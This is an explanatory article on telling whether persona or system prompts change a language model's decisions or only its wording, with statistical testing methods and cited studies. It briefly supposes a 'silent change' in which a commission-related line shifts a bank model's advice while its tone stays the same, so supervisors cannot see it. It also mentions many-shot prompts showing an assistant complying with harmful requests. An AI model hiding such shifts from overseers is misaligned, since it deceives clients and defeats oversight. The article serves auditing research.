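# Telling Whether a Prompt Changes What a Language Model Does or Only How It Says It

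## What would count as a change in behavior rather than in wording

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write different answers when different text comes before the task. Developers rely on this when they write instructions, describe a character for the model to play or supply background facts. The tone and vocabulary nearly always change, but the choices inside the answers may not, and reading one answer will rarely show whether they did.

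In an invented example, a bank uses a model as an investment assistant and asks it to choose between a portfolio of mostly shares and one of mostly bonds for a 58-year-old client with modest savings. Over 100 runs, the model recommends the shares 70 times. The bank then adds the instruction "You are a cautious financial adviser." Over another 100 runs, the answers open with a warning about risk and mention the 2008 crash. A client who read one of them would think she had received careful advice, but the model still recommends the shares 70 times.

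### How a prompt reaches the output

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study this procedure formally in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities gives a probability for the whole text, so a model with a given prompt has a distribution over answers, and any single answer is one draw from it.

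A conditioning signal is text placed before the task to shift the distribution of the model's responses. The most common kind is the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user's messages. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a particular character or kind of person, and developers often put it in the system prompt.

The model turns text into probabilities for the next token by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Training sets the model's parameters and a prompt doesn't change them, so a prompt can affect the answer only through the activations.

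### Decisions and decision policies

To test whether a prompt changes what a model does, we first have to define which part of the output counts as behavior. A coding rule g maps the whole output y to a label a = g(y). This label is the decision, the part of the output that matters for the outcome. In the bank's case, g returns "shares" or "bonds" and discards everything else. For a model that operates a computer, g might return the command it ran.

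The decision policy gives the probability of each possible decision by the model in each situation. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses π(y | x, c) for the distribution of responses y to a question x under a system prompt c. The probability of a decision is the sum of π(y | x, c) over all responses y to which g gives that decision's label.

Behavior has to be compared in each situation because people act differently in different settings, and a model playing a person should too. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) reports that a fixed persona makes each simulated person behave almost the same in every situation, while real people vary far more. A tester who tried only one situation could not detect this lack of variation.

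A conditional behavior change is a change in the decision policy that occurs only when the conditioning signal is present. Surface rephrasing changes the wording, tone or self-description but leaves the decision policy as it was. The bank's cautious adviser is an example of surface rephrasing, at least for that one client and choice.

### Splitting a change into two parts

The two kinds of change can be measured on one scale. Let P be the distribution of texts the model writes with the signal, and Q the distribution without it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, expresses how far apart they are:

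KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all possible texts y.

The divergence between the two distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as the signal makes the model write things it would otherwise rarely write. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Every text has exactly one label under g. The probability of a text is therefore the probability of its label times the probability of that text among all texts with the same label:

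P(y) = P(a) · P(y | a), and likewise Q(y) = Q(a) · Q(y | a).

Put these into the logarithm and the product turns into a sum:

ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) = ln( P(a) / Q(a) ) + ln( P(y | a) / Q(y | a) ).

Averaging both sides over texts drawn from P gives the result:

KL(outputs) = KL(decisions) + Σ P(a) · KL(wording given a).

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, a textbook fact that Arnon and colleagues state in general form. The first term is the conditional behavior change, and the second is the average difference in wording between answers that reach the same decision. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) uses the same kind of split for artificial grammars, dividing the divergence into one part for each component of a sentence.

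Suppose the bank's instruction had worked, and had turned a 70/30 preference for shares into 30/70. The decision term is

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.339 nats.

Now suppose the instruction is to talk like a pirate, and the choice stays at 70/30. Each logarithm in the decision term is ln(1), so the term is zero. For the wording term, assume there are only two styles, plain and pirate. Whichever portfolio the model recommends, it uses pirate style in 1 answer in 100 without the instruction and 99 in 100 with it. The wording term is then 0.99 × ln(99) + 0.01 × ln(1/99), or 4.50 nats, about thirteen times the divergence produced by reversing the advice.

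*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the divergence between two models' outputs is a sum of one term per token. If a change of voice adds 0.1 nats at each token, the total reaches 30 nats over 300 tokens, but a choice between two portfolios is still made only once. A large total divergence is therefore almost no evidence that a prompt changed a decision.

A small total is more informative than a large one because it limits how much the model's decisions can have changed. The wording term is never negative, so the decision term can't exceed the total. By Pinsker's inequality, a total of 0.02 nats means that the probability of any decision shifted by at most 10 percentage points.

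*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Polignano and colleagues gave an Italian language model several system prompts, including "You are a pirate". The model's mathematical accuracy varied with the persona, as did its voice. With the pirate prompt, the model sometimes came surprisingly close to the correct square root, while its own default prompt gave the largest errors. A prompt that looks purely stylistic may therefore also change the model's decisions, so that effect has to be measured.

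### The coding rule decides where the line falls

The split is exact once the rule g is fixed, but the mathematics doesn't determine which g to use. Suppose the bank's shares portfolio comes in two versions, one with 80 percent in shares and one with 60 percent. When the model recommends shares without the cautious-adviser prompt, it picks each version half the time. With the prompt, it picks the milder version nine times in ten. If g records only "shares" or "bonds", the proportions are 70/30 in both conditions and the decision term is zero. If g also records the version, the decision term is 0.258 nats. The texts and the total divergence are the same under both rules, but the first counts those 0.258 nats as wording and the second, which the client would presumably want, counts them as decision.

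Researchers define a change in behavior differently. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forces a choice between answers A and B and compares the probabilities the model gives to each, so differences in wording can't affect the result. However, the forced choice may not match what the model would recommend in a page of free text. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) classifies free-text responses into eight courses of action, such as asking for missing information, answering, abstaining or criticizing a false premise.

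Fiction needs another kind of rule. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models play characters in worlds built from forty books and scripts, and labeled each consequential action by how hard the character pushed, on a five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line by force, theft or deceit. Two actions with the same label count as the same decision, even if they are worded differently. A second model assigned the labels without knowing whether each character had been given its persona. This matters because a coder who knows the condition may mistake cautious wording for a cautious action.

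For some tasks, what a model does can't be separated from how it says it. A chatbot's reply to a grieving person works mostly through its warmth, so a rule that ignored tone would miss the behavior. The same is true of two of the five personas that Li and colleagues study, the impolite and the apathetic. Their coding rule grades how strongly each response expresses the persona, from 0 to 4, and its definitions exclude features such as verbosity and directness. That seems the right way to handle such cases. Manner can count as behavior if researchers write down in advance which features of it count, since choosing the rule after seeing the outputs would let them reach either conclusion.

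### Four possible results

Wording may change or stay, and decisions may change or stay. For the bank, the combinations look like this:

| | Decisions stay | Decisions change |
|---|---|---|
| Wording stays | No effect: the usual voice, shares in 70 of 100 runs | Silent change: the usual voice, shares in 30 of 100 runs |
| Wording changes | Surface rephrasing: a worried voice, shares in 70 of 100 runs | Open change: a worried voice, shares in 30 of 100 runs |

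Most of the debate about personas concerns the bottom row, because a persona prompt that didn't change the wording would seem not to work. The top right cell, where the behavior changes but the wording doesn't, gets less attention, and it may be the worst of the four for anyone supervising a model. If the bank's system prompt included a line about which funds earn the bank a commission, the answers could keep their usual friendly tone and paragraph on diversification while the recommendation changed. Each answer would look like one the model might have given without that line, so a supervisor could detect the change only by counting recommendations over many runs with and without it.

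Even in the bottom right cell, tone is a poor guide to which way decisions shifted. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice on personal relationships that models gave under prompts such as "You are a native {Language} speaker" with advice they generated in that language. The persona answers used more tentative wording and less language about power. But in a forced choice between actions, the same personas leaned more toward confrontation and less toward redirecting the conflict, the opposite of what their tone suggested.

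The table also leaves out whether the model did what the persona calls for. A model can obey a persona without changing its behavior if the persona calls for what the model would have done anyway. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues removed the persona at each of 3,846 decision points in their replayed stories, kept the character's name, location and memories, and compared the two actions. On three choices in four, the action without the persona already fell within what the persona supports. The persona changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five. They use the term "adhere-but-empty" for cases where the model follows the persona but the persona has no effect. If the bank's model had favored bonds from the start, it would have fully obeyed the cautious-adviser prompt even though the prompt had no effect on its advice.

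### Five questions under one claim

The claim that a persona prompt "works" can mean at least five things:

1. Did the decisions move?
2. Did they move by more than a mere rewording of the prompt would move them?
3. Did they move in the intended direction?
4. Do they also move in situations that nobody tried when writing the prompt?
5. Did the prompt bring about a change inside the model that causes the new decisions?

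A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Even the first takes more than one pair of answers to settle, because a model that gives one answer 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent of the time will give different answers in 42 percent of pairs, even if the prompt stays the same. Zhou and colleagues remark that it is easy to get a model to change its answers but hard to know what the changes mean.

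The second question arises because models respond to phrasing. If "You are a cautious financial adviser" moves the choice by ten points and "You are a financial adviser who is cautious" moves it by two, then much of the ten-point effect comes from the wording rather than from caution. The language study used three phrasings of its persona, and their effects on forced choices differed in size but not in direction.

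A prompt can reliably change a model's decisions and still make some of them worse. In *R2A*, Zhang and colleagues gave a model one persona, an accountable professional who asks when information is missing and admits when a task is not feasible, and tested it on benchmarks chosen to match those principles. The same prompt raised scores on some tasks, barely changed them on others and lowered them on several.

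A difference in behavior found in one situation may not carry over to others. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same structure and the same four types of action, and varied only the story, which was a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a theft. Within one story, ten personas produced clearly different actions, so a test confined to that story would have given strong evidence that the personas change behavior. But a classifier trained to recognize the personas by their actions in one story identified them in another with 10.4 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 percent.

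The fifth question is the hardest to answer from text alone. A model might write as a medieval physician while its activations still represent the physician's beliefs as false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports roughly this pattern, in which models speak fluently in character but show weak commitment to the character's errors. Activations differ whenever the input differs, so a researcher who finds an internal difference also has to show that it produces the decision.

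### Two expectations

Researchers have different ideas of what a prompt does. One is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they credit the idea to earlier writers. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Representing what a character in a novel or a person on a forum wants and believes helps it predict what they will write next. On this account, a trained model can simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

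The forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, describes this in terms of probability. Pre-training gives the model a distribution over possible characters. Each later training example counts as evidence about which one the Assistant is, and the context at run time updates the distribution further. For example, a prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies, so the model keeps complying.

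If that is right, a persona prompt should affect decisions. Text that makes a cautious speaker more probable also makes cautious choices more probable, including choices the prompt never mentions, because cautious speakers in human writing tend to make cautious choices. Marks and colleagues cite supporting evidence from inside models. Some directions in the activations correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and system prompts can strengthen these directions, which cause the matching behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories took on the behavior of the characters that most resembled the Assistant, and that the result extended to personas set by a system prompt.

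Proponents of the persona selection model leave open how much of a model's behavior the Assistant character explains. They do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent character across contexts or that the simulation is always good, and they consider it possible that one persona is acting another. This possibility makes the view hard to test with a single failed prompt. If the bank's model sounds worried and still recommends shares, a defender can reply that the prompt selected the ordinary Assistant imitating a cautious adviser.

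The opposing view is that prompts mostly change how a model presents itself, while its choices follow preferences learned in training. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) write in *The Personality Illusion* that persona prompts "only steer surface-level self-reports". In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an introvert who will greet people warmly when told to, but will still prefer to talk with one person at a time. It is plausible that models behave similarly, because an instruction to be a certain sort of person is easy to satisfy with vocabulary and seldom specifies what that person would do in the case at hand.

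Liu and colleagues trained small open models to favor either logic or feeling, then prompted them to do the reverse. In one task, the model chose between machines about which it had more or fewer past observations. A 3-billion-parameter model without this training picked the less-observed machine in 74.3 percent of cases, and the version trained toward feeling did so in 31.3 percent. A prompt to favor logic raised these rates to 78.6 and 66.3 percent, respectively. The remaining gap of 12.3 points shows that the prompt did not fully remove the effect of training, which fits the view that prompts change only how a model presents itself. But that view can't explain the 35-point increase in how often the trained model chose the less-observed machine.

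The two views differ most clearly in what they predict about decisions that the prompt does not name. Suppose a client asks the bank's cautious adviser whether to guarantee a friend's loan. The answer should shift toward no if the prompt has selected a cautious character, but should not change if the prompt has only supplied a manner of speaking. Results from the games of Wang and colleagues tend to support the second outcome. The personas that kept their character from one story to the next were largely those whose descriptions pointed to an available action, such as preferring to learn through conversation. When the researchers removed the action words from one such description and kept its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95 percent. This counts against a strong form of the persona selection model, though the language models tested, including GPT-4o, are well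 behind those now in use. Much of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from training, where a narrow lesson can change behavior in unrelated settings, and a sentence in a system prompt may be much weaker evidence about who is speaking than thousands of training examples.

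## Testing whether the distribution of outputs has moved

The simplest check, asking the model the same question once without the prompt and once with it, proves almost nothing when a program samples the tokens. With the bank's 70/30 split, 42 percent of such pairs would disagree even if the prompt changed nothing. If the cautious-adviser prompt reversed the split to 30/70, 58 percent would disagree. A disagreement is therefore only 1.4 times as likely under a complete reversal as under no change.

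Setting the temperature (which controls randomness) to zero doesn't help much, because the model then always picks the most probable token. If the choice between shares and bonds depends on one token, a fall in the leading token's probability from 70 to 55 percent leaves the answer unchanged, while a fall from 51 to 49 percent reverses it. A tester needs many sampled answers from each condition to detect a change in the distribution.

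### Distribution-based perturbation analysis

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a general procedure for comparing such samples, called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It works on any model that can answer questions, and the "perturbation" can be any change to the prompt. The steps below apply it to the bank, with k = 20 answers per condition.

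1. Draw k answers without the cautious-adviser prompt and k answers with it.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding. This is a list of numbers from a separate model, whose training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way.
3. Build two sets of similarities. The set P₀ holds the similarity of every pair of answers written without the prompt, 190 pairs in all, and shows how much the answers vary anyway. The set P₁ holds the similarity of each answer written without the prompt to each answer written with it, which makes 400 pairs.
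4. Measure how far apart P₀ and P₁ are. If the prompt has no effect, an answer from one condition should resemble an answer from the other about as closely as two baseline answers resemble each other.
5. Find out by shuffling how often a distance this large would arise by chance.

For the fourth step, Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P₀ + P₁):

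JSD(P₀, P₁) = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M).

Unlike KL, it gives the same result in either order and can't exceed 1 bit when the logarithms are to base 2.

The shuffling is a permutation test. Pool the 40 answers, deal them at random into two groups of 20, and compute the distance again as if these groups were the two conditions. Repeat this B times and count how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

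p = (1 + count) / (1 + B).

If 12 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, p is 13/1000, or 0.013. A tester using the 5 percent level would reject the null hypothesis that the prompt has no effect on the distribution of answers. The added 1 counts the real grouping, which is one of the possible groupings. Without it, p could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

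### Why the answers are what gets shuffled

Shuffling is valid because of a property called exchangeability. If the prompt has no effect, all 40 answers are independent draws from one distribution, so any 20 of them are equally likely to carry the label "cautious adviser". The real distance should therefore look like a typical shuffled distance.

The similarity scores don't have this property. Each baseline answer enters 39 of the 590 scores, so an odd one lowers 39 scores together. Shuffling the scores would treat them as 590 separate pieces of evidence when there are only 40 answers, and the p-values could be far too small. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) assumed the scores were exchangeable in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, an earlier version of the work. The 2025 version corrects this by shuffling the raw outputs.

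Exchangeability can also fail for practical reasons. If the bank collects its baseline answers in March and its cautious-adviser answers in June, and the vendor updates the model in between, the test may reject because of the update. Alternating the two conditions within one session avoids this.

### What the test found for personas

In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction before it, such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles to change them. The table gives the JSD for two models, with an asterisk where p was below 0.05. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment that used the embedding model Jasper instead of OpenAI's ada-002.

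| Persona | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, Jasper embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09* |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.04* |
| Conference reviewer | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.14* |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.48* |

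With ada-002, the results mostly fit the prediction. No medical role had a significant effect on either model, and five of the eight results for other roles were significant. The distances are hard to interpret on their own. GPT-4's distance for the doctor role, 0.22, is well above zero but not significant, because two small sets of similarities differ somewhat even when the distribution of outputs hasn't changed.

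The last column is more troubling because all eight personas, including the doctor and the nurse, had a significant effect with Jasper, as they did with two further embedding models. The choice of distance also matters. In another repeat, the doctor persona's effect was not significant by JSD but had p below 0.001 by three versions of energy distance. The ranking of personas stays fairly stable, as Rauba and colleagues emphasize, with the comedian and the child usually near the top, but whether the doctor persona has a significant effect depends on which embedding and distance the tester picks.

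### What an embedding registers

Rauba and colleagues interpret a rejection as a shift in meaning. They openly assume that similarity between embeddings follows human judgments of similarity. When GPT-4 answered as a comedian, it may have given different medical advice, or the same advice with jokes. The test can't distinguish the two, and the evidence on embeddings suggests that the jokes alone could produce a rejection.

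In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) measured how embedding similarity responds to changes in style and in fact, using 8,327 short texts. Each text was paired with a rewrite that changed the style but kept the facts, and with a near-identical copy that changed one fact, such as beryllium for magnesium in a physics abstract. A small embedding model gave the altered copies an average similarity to the original of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for the rewrites, and ranked the altered copy closer in 99.58 percent of cases. Length explains part of the gap, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, but the altered copies also scored much higher where the rewrites had grown least. After Adeola trained the model to put facts before style, it still ranked the altered copy closer in about 70 percent of cases.

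A single "not" can reverse a recommendation, and embeddings handle negation poorly. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and a negation of it. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth placed them equally close. Over a larger set, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77 percent of the time when people had judged the paraphrase nearly identical in meaning to the original. For looser paraphrases, which human raters scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the models did no better than chance. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats hedging as a related weakness, which matters for a persona meant to be cautious.

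Some evidence suggests, however, that general-purpose embedding models are poor at identifying style. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 text models on tasks that depend on style, such as recognizing an author. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose model, scored 34.7 out of 100, while the best specialized style model scored 50.8. General-purpose embeddings can still change when the style does. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that embeddings of senators' tweets and bill summaries tended to cluster by source, even when a tweet and a bill concerned the same subject.

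Embeddings separate topics well. When Adeola's untrained model searched a mixed collection for other versions of a text, nearly 99 percent of its nearest matches were right, whatever their style. But a persona test holds the topic fixed. All of the bank's answers concern the same client and the same two portfolios, so they differ only in voice and in the few words that give the recommendation. None of these studies ran the permutation test on such a case, so the size of the error is unknown. The test would probably reject with few samples if the prompt added a pirate voice, but it would need many more to detect a switch from shares to bonds in the usual voice.

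### Testing the decisions themselves

The most direct repair is to apply the coding rule first and run the test on the labels. A tester might keep the rest of the procedure and define similarity as 1 when two labels match and 0 when they don't, but this version has a gap. Let p be the probability of recommending shares without the prompt and q the probability with it. Two baseline answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A baseline answer matches an answer written with the prompt with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The difference between these is

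(p − q)(2p − 1),

which is zero whenever p is one half. A prompt that took the bank's model from 50/50 to 90/10 would leave P₀ and P₁ alike, and the test would have almost no chance of detecting it. The gap arises because the procedure never compares the answers written with the prompt with one another.

*AgentProv* (2026), a method for checking companies that sell access to models, avoids this problem. It compares which tools a reference model and a suspect model choose in the same situations. Its statistic also uses the pairs within the second sample, and it reduces to the sum of the squared differences between the frequencies of each choice, which is zero only when all the frequencies agree. The sum is 0.32 both for a move from 70/30 to 30/70 and for a move from 50/50 to 90/10.

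JSD works too if the tester computes it on the labels rather than on similarities. For 70/30 and 30/70 the average distribution is 50/50, and each of the two lies the same distance from it:

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.119 bits.

The JSD is therefore 0.119 bits. It can't be compared with the 0.22 for GPT-4's doctor, which is the distance between two sets of similarity scores. The pirate prompt leaves the choice at 70/30, so the JSD of the labels is zero however much the wording differs, because it measures only the decision term of the chain rule.

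### How many answers the test needs

Coded decisions also make it easy to calculate the sample size in advance. Suppose the bank's model recommends shares 70 percent of the time without the prompt. The table shows how many answers each condition needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of a given size, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Shares recommended with the prompt | JSD of the labels (bits) | Answers per condition |
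|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.119 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.030 | 93 |
| 60% | 0.008 | 356 |
| 65% | 0.002 | 1,377 |

These figures use the normal approximation. An exact permutation test needs slightly more answers, closer to 30 than 24 in the top row. The number of answers needed is roughly 2.8 divided by the JSD. With twenty answers per condition, a test can therefore detect a reversal of the advice but will usually miss a ten-point shift, which would matter to a bank with thousands of clients.

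If a tester runs independent tests on eight personas at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34 percent when no persona has any effect. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. For eight personas the threshold becomes 0.00625, so the tester needs at least 159 shuffles to get a p-value that low, and about 60 percent more answers to keep the same power as a single test at the 5 percent level.

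The test assumes that the labels are right. If the person or model coding the answers misreads one in ten share recommendations as bonds when the tone is worried, a rate that stayed at 70 percent will be recorded as 63 percent, and a large enough sample will make that difference statistically significant. A coder who doesn't know the condition can still notice the tone, so some answers in each tone need to be checked by hand. The test also can't detect changes in anything the coding rule leaves out, such as which version of the shares portfolio the model recommends.

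### Rewriting the answers into one style

Some outputs are hard to code because nobody knows beforehand which decisions might change. For these, a tester can have another model rewrite every answer in one neutral style and then run the embedding test on the rewrites. This assumes the rewriting removes the voice completely and leaves the decision unchanged.

Rewriting a text may not remove all evidence of which model wrote it. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier to recognize which of seven models had written passages about financial risk. Its accuracy was 98.7 percent on the original passages, 53.1 percent after paraphrasing and 29.0 percent after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Guessing would give 14 percent. A classifier trained on examples of rewritten text was over 99 percent accurate on those kinds of rewrite, so the rewrites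 still contained traces of the source model, but different ones from those the first classifier had learned to use.

Sun, Yin and colleagues got a similar result with five chat models in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). After another model had paraphrased the answers, a classifier trained on the paraphrases identified the source model 91.4 percent of the time. With one-paragraph summaries, its accuracy was 58.1 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in content as well as style. That may be right, but style left over after the rewriting would produce the same figures. A tester who finds a difference after neutral rewriting faces the same ambiguity, although two personas of one model probably leave fainter traces of style than two different models.

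Rewriting can reduce false alarms caused by voice, but it doesn't help with negation, because an embedding that barely changes when "not" is added to the original answer will barely change when "not" is added to the rewrite. The rewriting model may also turn a hesitant recommendation into a firm one, so it is worth coding a sample of answers before and after rewriting.

Fan and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less computation. It removes from the embeddings whatever a linear classifier could use to predict an unwanted label, such as language or source. In one multilingual search task, this raised the rate at which the top result was the right document from 18 to 83 percent. Their analysis assumes that the unwanted label is uncorrelated with the content, but a persona test is meant to find out whether the two are correlated. If the tester erases the label "with the prompt", the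 outputs with and without the prompt will necessarily have the same average embedding, and the erasure may remove any change in the advice as well as the change in voice. The tester would have to learn what to erase from other texts, in which the voice varies and the recommendation doesn't.

### When the test does not reject

A p-value above 0.05 means the sample did not show a difference under the chosen measure. Rauba and colleagues state that it doesn't show the two output distributions to be identical. Suppose the bank observes 70 share recommendations in 100 answers under each condition. The estimated change is zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −13 to +13 percentage points. To narrow it to five points either way, the bank would need about 650 answers per condition.

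Armstrong reports such a result well. In a separate experiment, he compared two rules for choosing the text on which a model is repeatedly retrained, with five runs for each rule, and measured how fast the models got worse. The rates differed by 0.176 points per generation. He compared this difference with those from all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five, which gave p = 0.746. The confidence interval ran from −0.794 to 1.267, and he estimated by simulation that the experiment had a 48 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one point. He therefore does not call the two rules equivalent.

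A failure to reject can also depend on the length of the prompt. When Rauba and colleagues varied the input from 100 to 900 tokens, none of the eight personas, including the comedian, had a significant effect at 800 tokens or more. The researchers suggest that long contexts make the outputs more uniform. Real system prompts are often longer than 800 tokens, so a test with a short question may overstate the effect of a persona line in actual use.

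Testers often need to know whether a change is large enough to matter. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) include a tolerance in their test, which is the amount of change the tester is willing to ignore. They score each output for a specific behavior, such as toxicity, and detect shifts after a few hundred prompts. With a tolerance of five points, the bank could conclude from a rejection that its advice had moved by more than five points. To claim that the advice had moved by less, the bank would need a confidence interval that lies wholly inside the tolerance.

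### Variation between personas and within one

A tester with many personas can also compare how much answers vary between personas with how much they vary when one persona answers repeatedly. Costa, Alves and Vicente did this in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), using a standard questionnaire on moral judgment. Fifteen models each played 100 personas and answered each of its 30 questions ten times per persona, on a scale from 0 to 5.

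Costa and colleagues measure variation within a persona by taking the standard deviation of its ten ratings on each question, then averaging over all personas and questions. They call the inverse of this average robustness, R. They measure variation between personas by taking each persona's mean rating on a question, computing the standard deviation of these means across personas, and averaging over questions. They call this susceptibility, S. The product R × S is the spread between personas as a multiple of the spread within one.

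In every model tested, the persona moved the ratings by much more than sampling noise would. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, R was 107.7 and S was 0.751, so ratings differed about 80 times as much between personas as between repeated answers from the same persona. For DeepSeek V3, R was 3.27 and S was 0.698, so they differed only 2.3 times as much, which is still far more than chance would produce. DeepSeek's ratings varied by about 0.31 within a persona, so averages of ten ratings would differ by about 0.10 if the personas had no effect, but they differed by 0.70.

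The models differed mainly in their noise, since S ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 while R varied 33-fold. R also depends heavily on temperature, which Costa and colleagues set at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, repeated answers become identical and R grows without limit, so an R of 80 is weak evidence of how the same model behaves at ordinary settings.

Because the ratings are numbers, a change of voice can't inflate S the way it can inflate a distance between embeddings. But a rating is the model's description, in character, of its moral views, which may not match what the model would do. S also includes any effect of how each persona description is worded.

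## Separating the effect of a condition from the effect of rewording the prompt

Two persona descriptions differ in wording as well as in meaning, so a difference between their results may come from either. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how easily a tester can mistake one for the other. They took 919 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA collection, choosing only questions where the patient's gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions when they swapped every gendered word, and to 14.1 percent when they instead reworded one sentence in each question and kept its meaning. Without the second figure, a tester could take the first as evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

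The flip rate is the share of items on which an edit changes the answer. The smaller model's flip rates for the gender edit and for rewording differed by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.272, implying a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 points). A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers under both edits, 7.4 percent for gender and 6.0 percent for rewording, and the gap was significant (p = 0.038). The larger model probably did respond to gender, but the 1.4-point gap was only about a fifth of its flip rate for gender.

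### Why every edit is a compound treatment

Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the prompt's wording. In causal inference, such an edit is a compound treatment, because it changes both the factor of interest and the text that expresses it. A tester could swap the pronouns, write "female" in the first line or change the patient's name. Each version might change the model's answer by a different amount, in which case "the effect of gender on the answer" has no single value.

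Persona prompts also change several things at once. If the bank tests only one wording of its cautious adviser prompt and the advice changes, it can't tell how much of the change is due to the caution and how much to the rest of the wording.

Yang and colleagues compare the edit with harmless rewordings of the same size. If the edit changes the model's behavior no more than the rewordings do, the tester has no grounds for attributing the change to the factor of interest.

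### Three baselines

Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes as many tokens as the edit under test. For each question, they compute the share of tokens that the edit changes. Another model then has up to 50 attempts to reword the original so that the share it changes is within half a percentage point of the edit's. One 58-token question describes a patient whose arms ache after sneezing. The gender swap replaces one token, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat" to "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is.

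The paraphrase and the edit need to be similar in size because larger rewordings change more of a model's answers. On two of three questions about medical triage, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family flipped 5 to 6 percent of its answers when a paraphrase changed 5 percent of the tokens, and 13 to 14 percent when it changed 60 percent. Comparing an edit with a much heavier paraphrase would therefore understate the edit's effect, and comparing it with a much lighter one would overstate it.

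A simpler baseline is to put the same irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment," before every question. The sentence is easy to write and can't distort the patient's details, but it adds the same amount of text regardless of the size of the edit being tested.

The weakest baseline is the unchanged prompt, sampled repeatedly to measure how much its answers vary between runs. Any real effect should exceed that variation. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and used a permutation test to compare edited with unedited prompts in 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit's effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 combinations, but in 12 of those it was indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons use different statistics, so the change of baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2.

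Some persona studies compare the differences between personas only with the differences between reruns of the same prompt. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) reports that lists of recommended brands overlapped by 0.22 to 0.35 between personas and by 0.50 to 0.61 between reruns of one prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sampling noise therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it rewording alone would produce.

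### Divergence, flips and direction

Suppose a model answers yes to a question with probability 0.95 before an edit and 0.85 after it. A tester who records only the more probable answer sees no change, but the probability of no has tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15. If a hospital asked the model 1,000 such questions, one per patient, and sampled one answer to each, about 100 more patients would get a no after the edit.

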